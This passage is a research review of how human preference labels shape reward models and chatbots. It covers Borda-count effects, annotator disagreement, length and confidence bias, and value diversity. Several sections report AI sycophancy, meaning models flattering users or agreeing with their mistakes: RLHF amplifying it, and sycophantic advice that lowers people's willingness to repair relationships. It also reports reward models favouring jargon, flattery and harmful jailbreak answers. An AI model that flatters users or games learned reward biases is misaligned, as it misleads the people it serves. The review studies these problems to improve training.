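Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers in order of their Borda counts. The training penalty shows why. With enough data, and leaving aside a small term that keeps the scores from growing without limit, the penalty is lowest when each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

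Σ_b σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

Here σ(r_a − r_b) is the Bradley-Terry probability that someone prefers a to b. The left side rises with r_a, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

This order can contradict the majority. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. B beats A only 40 percent of the time but always beats C, for an average of 70 percent. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although most people prefer A. With the same preferences, the model would score A highest if C made up less than a fifth of the answers the developer sampled for comparison.

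Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew surveys to test how often the choice of alternatives could change the ranking of options. They estimated from the responses how strongly political groups favored each option, then varied how often each option appeared in simulated comparisons. The Borda ranking changed for 20 percent of the questions, and the top option changed for 9 percent. These changes are common enough to matter in a large dataset.

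The Borda count can also favor a compromise. In another of their examples, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 points on average, and medium ones 1 point. But if everyone picks the summary they like better, the medium one beats either alternative by two to one. If people's choices vary as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, it still wins, with 50.3 percent of the votes. Since length was the most common cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, real reward models may well do something similar, though many people would call a medium-length summary a reasonable compromise rather than a mistake.

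Ordinary noise in the labels does not cause these problems. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the reward model ranks answers by their average value if people's judgments vary around that average in the same way for every answer and independently across answers. Tired annotators who make mistakes equally often on every answer roughly meet this condition. Users divided over the Pell Grant violate it because they disagree about one kind of content, and one side cares much more than the other.

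The proofs assume many comparisons among the same answers to the same prompt. Preference datasets often have only one pair per prompt, so a real reward model has to combine wins across similar prompts. The Borda count therefore describes the result only approximately.

### Two labels from one person

Some improvement is possible if the developer records which labels came from the same annotator. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict how one person's choices on two comparisons go together, and use it to estimate how much people differ in the strength of their preference:

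variance in strength = Var(p_h) / σ′(g)²

Var(p_h) is the variance between people, which we can infer from the difference between retest agreement and ordinary agreement. σ′(g) is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the average gap. The annotators don't have to answer the same question twice, because the model can learn from their labels on different items.

The researchers used this estimate to correct direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. In a small simulation with three groups of users, ordinary DPO favored a compromise between the groups, while the corrected version favored the answers with the highest average value. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis also criticize the reliance on two-way comparisons in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2026). They argue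 that developers need preferences among three answers when they can't observe how annotators differ.

If people waver but all have the same probability of picking a given answer, Var(p_h) is zero and the correction disappears, as it should. Random answers from people with no view don't produce a correction either. But an annotator who has no view of the content and always picks the longer answer would appear to have a strong and lasting preference.

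### Whether to discard disputed pairs

The same researchers give an unexpected argument for a kind of consensus filter. Suppose one member of each of two groups labels every pair, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which they agree. If the groups prefer A by a and b points, the Bradley-Terry formula gives:

P(both pick A) / P(both pick B) = exp(a + b)

The unanimous labels reflect the total strength of preference. If one group prefers A by 1 point and the other prefers B by 10, members of the first group will sometimes pick B, but members of the second will hardly ever pick A. Nearly all the unanimous labels will therefore favor B, which is better on average. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any direct training penalty guaranteed to find the best chatbot for the average user must ignore the disputed labels.

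One experiment used Anthropic's dataset, with new labels from three simulated groups that preferred different lengths. A reward model trained on unanimous labels correctly ranked 93.9 percent of test pairs by their true average value, compared with 89.6 percent for one trained on a randomly chosen group's label for each pair. But the simulation redrew the labels on each pair until all three groups agreed. Real people with firm views might never agree on a pair, which would then be left out of the training data.

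This filter handles random answers from people with no opinion well, because someone who tosses a coin has a preference of 0 points, which leaves the odds unchanged. Carelessness is a bigger problem. The method treats all inconsistency as a sign of weak preference, so it gives less weight to people who care a lot but click carelessly. An ordinary consensus filter doesn't ensure that every group has labeled every pair.

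An early experiment suggested that developers should keep some of the pairs that annotators disagree on. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained four reward models to judge summaries of Reddit posts, each on 2,000 comparisons. They trained one model on the pairs with the highest agreement among annotators, one on those with the lowest, one on pairs from the full range of agreement and one on a random sample. Annotators split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a question about a road trip, but voted 22 to 0 on a pair about dating a married man.

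The model trained on the full range was the most accurate and led to the best summaries when the researchers used it to train another model. The low-agreement model did worst on both. Gooding and Mansoor suspect that clear-cut pairs teach mostly superficial differences. But the high-agreement model matched experts' ratings of factual consistency much better than the full-range model did (a rank correlation of 0.75 versus 0.35). It did worse on relevance (0.51 versus 0.74) and coherence (0.35 versus 0.54). Clear-cut pairs may therefore be enough to train a model to favor factually accurate summaries, while harder pairs may help it judge what a summary should include.

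The study is now mainly of historical interest, since it covered one task with small training sets and older models. Its advice doesn't depend on lasting differences between people, because close pairs can be informative even if everyone wavers on them, provided the labels lean toward the better answer. The poor result for the low-agreement pairs is to be expected if many of their labels were little better than random.

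### Predicting how people will divide

Researchers can also train a model to predict the split itself. Li and colleagues trained two small language models to state the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer the second answer. One label per pair of answers is enough for this, because their squared-error penalty is lowest on average when the stated probability matches the share of annotators who prefer that answer.

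For one of the models, Gemma-2-9B, training lowered the average squared error in the predicted share to 0.076, compared with 0.107 for the best prompting method without training and 0.084 for a simple rescaling of the model's confidence. The trained model picked the majority's answer 87 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the best alternative, and its predictions depended less on the order of the answers. However, the simple rescaling was slightly better calibrated, where perfect calibration means, for example, that predictions of 70 percent come true 70 percent of the time.

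Gemini 2.5 Flash stood in for the people in this experiment by playing randomly chosen characters. Li and colleagues also tested the model on 1,000 pairs, each judged by three human experts. It matched the majority on 73 percent of them, compared with 66 percent for GPT-4, but the test didn't measure whether the model's predicted shares matched the human ones.

Predicting the share of votes for each answer is useful even when all the variation is noise, because the developer learns that the next label is uncertain. But the developer can't tell from the share whether to serve two groups with different preferences or ignore some labeling mistakes. The share also includes votes from people who have no real preference. Li and colleagues removed one source of such votes by including every pair in both orders, so that the model couldn't learn to favor the first answer. This wouldn't prevent it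 from learning to favor confident wording.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead predict a range of possible scores for each answer. One version uses an average score μ and a spread s, as the later models in *Diverging Preferences* did, and the probability of preferring A is:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every probability the same, so the labels alone can't determine the averages and spreads. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that adding two reference points, called anchors, solves this problem, and reports better results than other methods on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

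Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on Anthropic's data, where some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input did not include which criterion the annotator had used. When trained on helpfulness labels alone, the model attributed 89 percent of the variation in scores to the text of the answers, and when trained on harmlessness labels alone, 77 percent. When it was trained on both, the figure fell to 53 percent, which indicated that the labels depended on information missing from the input.

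They then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One answer in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

| Reward model | Scored the harmful answer higher | Matched helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
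| Range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range did not help by itself, and the rate of harmful choices rose. The improvement came from judging each answer by the low end of its range (the bottom 1 percent), which penalizes an answer with both favorable and unfavorable labels.

The low end is also low when annotators make more mistakes on a certain kind of answer or have no opinion about it, and this method can't distinguish those cases from a real conflict. The extra caution may be justified for dangerous requests, but for poems it would penalize any style that gets inconsistent labels.

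### Describing each annotator

Other methods try to predict what each person will choose. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn some of a person's past ratings into a list of values that might explain them. A second model then used this profile to predict the person's other ratings. For example, it gave a 92 percent chance that someone who believes strongly in individual liberty would rate refusing a vaccine "moral", and a 94 percent chance that someone who puts the collective good first would rate it "immoral".

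The method needs several ratings from each annotator, though annotators don't have to rate the same items. On a survey of American opinions, profiles raised accuracy from 52.0 to 60.3 percent. Demographics, which included party and ideology, did slightly better (61.0 percent) because the survey was political. On hate speech, demographics hardly helped, and sorting people into eight groups by profile raised accuracy only from 70.5 to 73.1 percent. The results for PRISM, the one dataset of chatbot preferences, were too noisy for firm conclusions.

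Sorensen and colleagues report that profiles keep more than 70 percent of the usable information in a person's past ratings, though that information is fairly limited. On the opinion survey, using the profile lowered the average log loss from 0.987 to 0.870 (12 percent), while using up to 32 of the past ratings themselves lowered it by 16 percent. The researchers call the remaining uncertainty irreducible, but without repeated questions it could also include lasting views that the profile did not capture.

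If people were only inconsistent, profiles would not improve predictions on average, because a person's past inconsistencies don't predict their future ones. The improvement is therefore evidence of lasting differences between people, though some of these could be habits of using the scale rather than values. An individual annotator's profile can still be wrong. The instructions allow the model to speculate, so it would probably produce a plausible list of values even for someone who had answered at random. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people whose ratings fit no profile well may be such annotators, which would make them good candidates for a retest.

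Xu and Jurgens note that models of annotators risk fitting the noise in a dataset. The most successful methods in their survey use partial pooling, which starts from what annotators have in common and adjusts for each person only as far as that person's labels support. The adjustments stay small when the differences between annotators are only noise.

### Grouping labels by the values behind them

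Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, group labels by the reasons that accompany them, by a fixed list of values, or by the annotators' demographic traits. Their model learns a separate adjustment for each group. On Anthropic's data, with seven categories such as empathy and justice, it predicted 64 percent of the choices correctly, compared with 60 percent for the same model without groups and 59 percent for a version trained only on majority labels.

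The model trained on majority labels also gave the least trustworthy probabilities in five of the six main tests. In one test on moral duties, a 10-point rise in its predicted probability of a label corresponded to a rise of only 5.6 points in the label's actual frequency. The rise was 7.9 points without the majority filter and 9.9 points with value groups.

The comparison favors the grouped model because it is given the group at test time and the other models aren't. When the researchers grouped by reasons, they took the group from the reason given for the same label that the model had to predict. A reason that mentions protecting life can reveal the verdict on a dangerous act, and a chatbot would not have that reason before answering. Anthropic's data also contained only 74 cases with conflicting labels on the same pair, so the gain on that data provides little evidence about disagreement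 between people.

Grouping by reasons can make noise look like a conflict of values. Someone who picks the frank answer on Monday and the gentle one on Thursday may give a sincere reason each time, honesty the first time and kindness the second. The method would assign the two labels to different values and could predict both correctly. This is especially likely with the constructed preferences that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. Grouping by demographics avoids this problem because a person's traits stay the same between the two days. If the labels contained only noise, every demographic group would get roughly the same prediction.

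## Where annotators agree and the labels still mislead

A model can learn the wrong thing from labels that pass all three tests, as it would if annotators everywhere preferred long, confident answers to correct ones. Labels can also mislead when annotators agree for different reasons, or when none of the answers they can choose from is the kind that many of them want.

### A majority for the worse answer

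When most annotators share a bias, buying more labels for each comparison makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong and the developer more confident in the result. If 60 percent of annotators favor the worse answer, a majority vote of eleven annotators, as in the previous section, is wrong 75 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is wrong about 98 percent of the time.

Reinforcement learning can exaggerate a bias in much the same way. Suppose 60 percent of the labels favor answers that agree with a mistaken user over answers that correct the mistake. With the same weak penalty for drifting (β = 0.1) as in the previous section's example, a chatbot that starts out agreeing half the time ends up agreeing about 98 percent of the time.

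Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze how training on preference labels can increase sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy initially grows when answers that agree with the user score higher on average than the chatbot's other answers, so a small bias in the labels can be enough. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop this growth. Because users are often right, a developer needs some way to detect unwarranted agreement to apply the penalty sensibly.

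### Longer answers

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most direct recent tests of how length affects preference labels. In it, 51 lawyers judged legal documents, such as a checklist for a securities offering. A language model had written each one with instructions to make the analysis excellent, good or intermediate. In direct comparisons, the lawyers preferred the document written to the higher standard 66.9 percent of the time, but that document was also longer in 99.3 percent of the comparisons.

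To separate length from quality, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. They kept the excellent document in each pair and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one had 600, the new version had about 1,400. The lawyers had preferred the excellent document 70.3 percent of the time, but now preferred it 43.7 percent of the time, a drop of 26.7 points (95 percent interval, 11 to 41).

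A simple model divides the original preference into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

before = 0.5 + Q + L

after = 0.5 + Q − L

Solving these gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q, so about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for the excellent documents was associated with length. Yang and colleagues caution that this need not be a bias. A longer analysis may cover more exceptions, and the new versions may have improved in ways other than length. In the original comparisons, the lawyers were also not clearly more likely to prefer the longer document when the difference in length was larger.

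The effect seems to be smaller in ordinary preference data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds a consistent but modest tendency to choose longer answers. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, annotators tended to favor the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large.

A reward model can learn a bias that its annotators don't have. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to add padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness to answers while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair of answers, with 100 pairs for each feature. On average, adding a feature made people slightly less likely to prefer an answer (a correlation of −0.12) but made a strong reward model more likely to score it higher (+0.36).

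Jargon shows how labels can mislead a reward model. In the data used to train the reward models, when only one answer in a pair contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time. Technical terms often appear in knowledgeable answers, so the annotators may have been choosing the knowledge rather than the jargon. The reward models, however, favored added jargon so strongly that their rankings contradicted the human majority on more than half of the test pairs. They also scored the version with a list higher 89.5 percent of the time, but people mostly agreed with that preference.

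Developers can partly correct such biases by training on better comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the padded or flattering version was marked as worse. Across all five features, this lowered the rate at which the models contradicted the human majority from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The method works only for biases that the developer has already thought of.

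### Confidence, careful checking and expertise

A confident tone can hide errors from annotators. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), language models wrote answers in an assertive or a cautious tone, and crowdworkers marked factual errors. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers. The crowdworkers had missed errors overall, and they missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones.

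In another experiment with the same kind of task, annotators' chance-corrected agreement about factual errors was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues call good. Annotators can therefore agree fairly well on a judgment that tone distorts. When the researchers checked carefully, they reached a different verdict, although they acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased. They also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its overall quality rating, but good answers may sound more assertive.

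More recently, *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) studied people working with an AI partner. They accepted 59 percent of a set of wrong statements, but only 34 percent when the researchers added expressions of doubt to exactly those statements. When the doubts followed the AI's uncertainty instead, they fell on 29 wrong and 13 correct statements, and the researchers found no significant change in acceptance. Cautious wording is most useful to an annotator if the model's uncertainty matches its errors.

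These influences can affect experts too, but experts seldom choose an answer they judge less safe. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected 26,804 comparisons of medical answers from at least 736 clinicians. In 5,168 of them, the same clinician also rated both answers on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. Clinicians chose the answer they rated less accurate only 2.1 percent of the time, and the one they rated more harmful 4.0 percent of the time.

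The researchers emphasize larger figures, the 39 percent of votes in which the chosen answer was no more accurate than the other and the 46 percent in which it was no less harmful. Most of these were ties, in which the clinician had rated the two answers equally and had to choose on some other ground. Such votes are not mistakes, but they don't show which answer is safer, which is a problem for anyone who reads a preference ranking as a safety ranking.

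Length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (pseudo-R² of 0.59 versus 0.55). Elhassan and colleagues call the first group surface features, but completeness is more than that in medicine, since an answer that leaves out a warning sign can be dangerous. The clinicians may also have adjusted their ratings to fit their choices, as the MultiPref annotators may have done, so real conflicts between preference and safety could be more common than 2 to 4 percent.

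### Flattery

Bias toward flattery is harder to correct by careful checking, because the annotator is often the person being flattered. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict that Reddit users had blamed on the narrator. They imagined themselves in the narrator's place and read an AI answer that either took the narrator's side or didn't. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

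People rated the sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality in both experiments. Those answers also made them more convinced they were in the right (by 62 percent in the first experiment and 25 percent in the second) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 28 and 10 percent). A reward model trained on such ratings would give higher scores to advice that people like but that makes them less willing to repair their relationships.

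However, more flattery does not always earn better ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of the same language model. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, and two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees. When simulated users repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6 percent, and the most sycophantic version 8.7 percent. Naveed and Fain then assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of the four versions and another 198 to get feedback on emails they had written.

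People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. The final emails were about equally good in all four groups. With only about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could have missed small differences. Still, the results suggest that people may penalize contradiction more than they reward extra praise. If so, training on their labels would make an honest chatbot less likely even if annotators did not prefer extra praise.

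The direction of the bias also depends on who supplies the labels. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how closely traits match human choices, using a form of kappa that is positive when people favor the trait. Agreeing with a user who is factually wrong scores −0.36 in MultiPref and −0.08 in PRISM, but +0.29 in data from an arena where users vote between chatbots. Structured formatting scores positive in all three (0.50, 0.46 and 0.24). The preference for structured formatting therefore looks more widely shared than the preference for false agreement, and comparing datasets can reveal a bias that is hidden when annotators within one dataset agree.

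### Written criteria as a remedy

If an overall preference mixes quality with length and tone, developers can ask annotators to judge specific criteria instead. When a clinician preferred one answer but rated the other as more accurate or less harmful, Elhassan and colleagues reversed the preference label before fitting the Bradley-Terry model. This changed the ranking of several models. The method can't correct errors that the clinician missed, because it relies on the clinician's own ratings.

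*JudgmentBench* seems to provide evidence against written criteria. The lawyers also scored documents using checklists that legal experts had written for each task. The checklist scores favored the document from the higher level only 54.2 percent of the time, compared with 66.9 percent for direct comparisons. Checklist scoring also took longer, with a median of 4.7 minutes instead of 1.9. On about three quarters of the criteria, documents from different levels got the same score.

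But the higher-level document was nearly always longer, so any method that rewards length would look accurate by this standard. Yang and colleagues estimate that if the documents in their follow-up had been equally long, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent one about 57 percent of the time, not far above the checklists' 54 percent. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different sets of documents and checklists may reward length too. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent advantage of direct comparisons could come from length.

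Written criteria are most useful for faults that someone can name in advance, such as a wrong dose or a missed filing deadline. Direct comparisons may be better for qualities that are hard to write criteria for, such as persuasiveness, if the developer balances the answers for length.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Even an unbiased, correct label omits the annotator's reason for choosing it. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tested how much this matters using 500 items from the ETHICS dataset, 100 for each of its five kinds of judgment. They selected items that seemed to depend on moral considerations rather than on common knowledge or obvious wording. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item and gave their reasons, and seven language models followed the same instructions.

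When annotators judged an everyday act wrong, they could tick any of ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness, respect and keeping promises. For an excuse from a duty, they marked whether it was irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong, or whether it made the duty impossible to fulfill. They could add principles if the case raised a moral issue. For claims about justice, they marked a single reason, such as whether the person deserved the treatment. They explained their judgments of well-being and virtue in their own words, and the researchers left those explanations out of the comparison.

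Two annotators gave the same verdict 88 percent of the time. The three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the annotators' majority verdict 88 to 89 percent of the time. Their reasons matched much less often. Each figure in the first two rows of the table is the number of principles that both chose divided by the number that either chose. Each figure in the last two rows is the share of cases in which both gave the same reason.

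| Reasons compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles behind duties | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Why a claim about justice is reasonable or not | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The study doesn't give a single figure for how often people reached the same verdict for different reasons, but its results imply a minimum for excuses. Two people classified an excuse the same way 63 percent of the time. If they agreed on verdicts about excuses as often as on verdicts in general, 88 percent, then in at least 25 percent of cases they agreed on the verdict but not on the reason.

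In one item, someone asked to pay cash at a toll booth refuses on the grounds that the car is stolen. All three annotators and all seven models rejected the excuse. Two of the annotators called it irrelevant, since a stolen car uses the road like any other, but every model called it morally wrong.

The difference would matter if the driver had borrowed the car from a sister. Someone who rejected the first excuse as irrelevant would reject this one for the same reason. A model that had learned only to condemn theft might accept it, because borrowing isn't theft. The label on the stolen car example is correct under both readings, so neither training on it nor a high score on similar test items can show which one the model has learned.

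The table shows that people differ from one another almost as much as they differ from models. Two people shared only 27 percent of the principles they cited for duties, compared with 24 percent for a person and a model. Much of the gap between people and models that Machidon and colleagues emphasize therefore comes from the variety of human reasons, or from the difficulty of choosing among overlapping categories.

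The models differed from people in a consistent direction, which individual variety would not explain. When judging excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often (38 percent), while the models chose "morally wrong" (56 to 57 percent). For duties, people cited keeping promises most often (27 percent), and models cited it far less. For everyday wrongs, the leading models cited respect more often than people did (26 compared with 18 percent), and people cited honesty and promises more often. The models also resembled one another more than people did, so a developer who tested several models could mistake their shared habits for the right reasons.

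The evidence is limited because the five annotators came from similar Central European backgrounds, and because a model's stated reason, like a person's, may not be what produced its verdict. Machidon and colleagues also made annotators choose one description of each excuse, although an excuse that mentions a stolen car could reasonably count as both irrelevant and immoral.

Collecting reasons with labels would at least show the developer where annotators agree for different reasons. The developer can then use those reasons to write new items, such as the borrowed car, on which they lead to different verdicts. Labels on those items would test what the model has learned without relying on its own explanation.

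### Preferences that no answer expressed

Annotators can choose only among the answers they see, and those answers usually come from language models. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes between the preferences a dataset can measure and the ones its annotators express. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both answers are secular, people who want a religious one have to choose by something else, such as tone or length. They may agree with everyone else and make the same choice a week later, but the labels won't show that they would have preferred a religious answer.

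In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured how common this problem is by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and for each chose among four answers in a local language. Three answers had been selected to differ in values, one at each end of a scale and one in between. The fourth was an ordinary answer from the language model Llama 3.3.

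Most of the requests used one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. The researchers gave each choice a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores on each scale.

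In every country, the average person was near the middle of both scales, but many people were clearly toward the ends, in every combination. People within a country differed substantially, while the two scales explained little of the variation between countries. A developer who compared only national averages would have concluded that people everywhere want much the same thing.

Some of this spread is probably noise. If the two scales were equally common, each person answered only about seven requests per scale. If people chose at random among the three selected answers, their average scores would center on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so they would also spread out in every direction. Asking the same people about new requests would show how much of the spread reflects lasting values.

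The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests freely and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the scales. GPT-4o had placed the survey's own answers correctly 80 to 91 percent of the time. In English, every model's average was almost always toward the secular and self-expression ends. Only 41 percent of the people scored at least as high on both scales as the models' lowest scores, so the models' range covered at most that share of people.

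The main analysis leaves out cases where people chose the ordinary Llama answer, so it is weak evidence of how satisfied they were with what chatbots normally write, and the 41 percent does not mean that the other 59 percent disliked the models' answers. The lean was also weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values. But a narrow range of answers limits what labels can record, whether or not people like those answers.

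### Offering more varied answers

Developers usually produce candidate answers by sampling, which means running a model several times with some randomness in its choice of words. On average, only 15 percent of sets of four sampled answers had at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30 percent had at least one that expressed survival values. If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, only about 8 percent of pairs would contain exactly one traditional answer. More randomness did not reliably help, since it can change the wording without changing the values.

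Zhang, Milli and colleagues tried a simple alternative, asking one model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values, without naming any values. Of the sets produced this way, 60 percent included a traditional answer and 53 percent included a survival answer. The researchers call the method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

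They then tested whether the change helps training, using requests from PRISM and three sets of answers: samples from one model, the original PRISM samples from 21 models, and deliberately varied answers from one model. GPT-4o labeled which answer was closer to a given value, such as tradition. They used the labels as examples in a prompt, for supervised training on the chosen answers, for direct preference optimization, and for reinforcement learning.

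With sampled answers, none of the methods moved the models effectively toward the chosen value. After the three kinds of training, the new model's answers beat the original's only about half the time. With varied answers, they won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. Asking one model for varied answers worked much better than sampling answers from 21 models.

The failure with sampled answers is strong evidence, because the labels came from a single judge that always applied the same value. Real annotators would have been noisier, which would have made learning harder. The success with varied answers is less certain, because GPT-4o also judged which model won. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect how GPT-4o represents traditional values, which could be a stereotype. The experiment shows that the labels became more informative, but it doesn't show that religious users would prefer the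 resulting chatbot.

The researchers used the same approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, which allows much better estimates of how opinion divides than the four people per pair in MultiPref. The median annotator took part in 26 conversations, which gives a personalized model more to learn from. The annotators came from a data labeling company rather than the national survey, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues also provide a smaller set balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

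Annotators explained 44 percent of their choices in writing. One liked an answer because it gave measured advice and recognized that children develop at their own pace. When a model is asked for answers reflecting diverse values, it can still leave some values out, and written explanations help reveal them. If an annotator writes that all four answers to a grieving user should have mentioned prayer, the developer learns of a preference that choosing among the four could not show.
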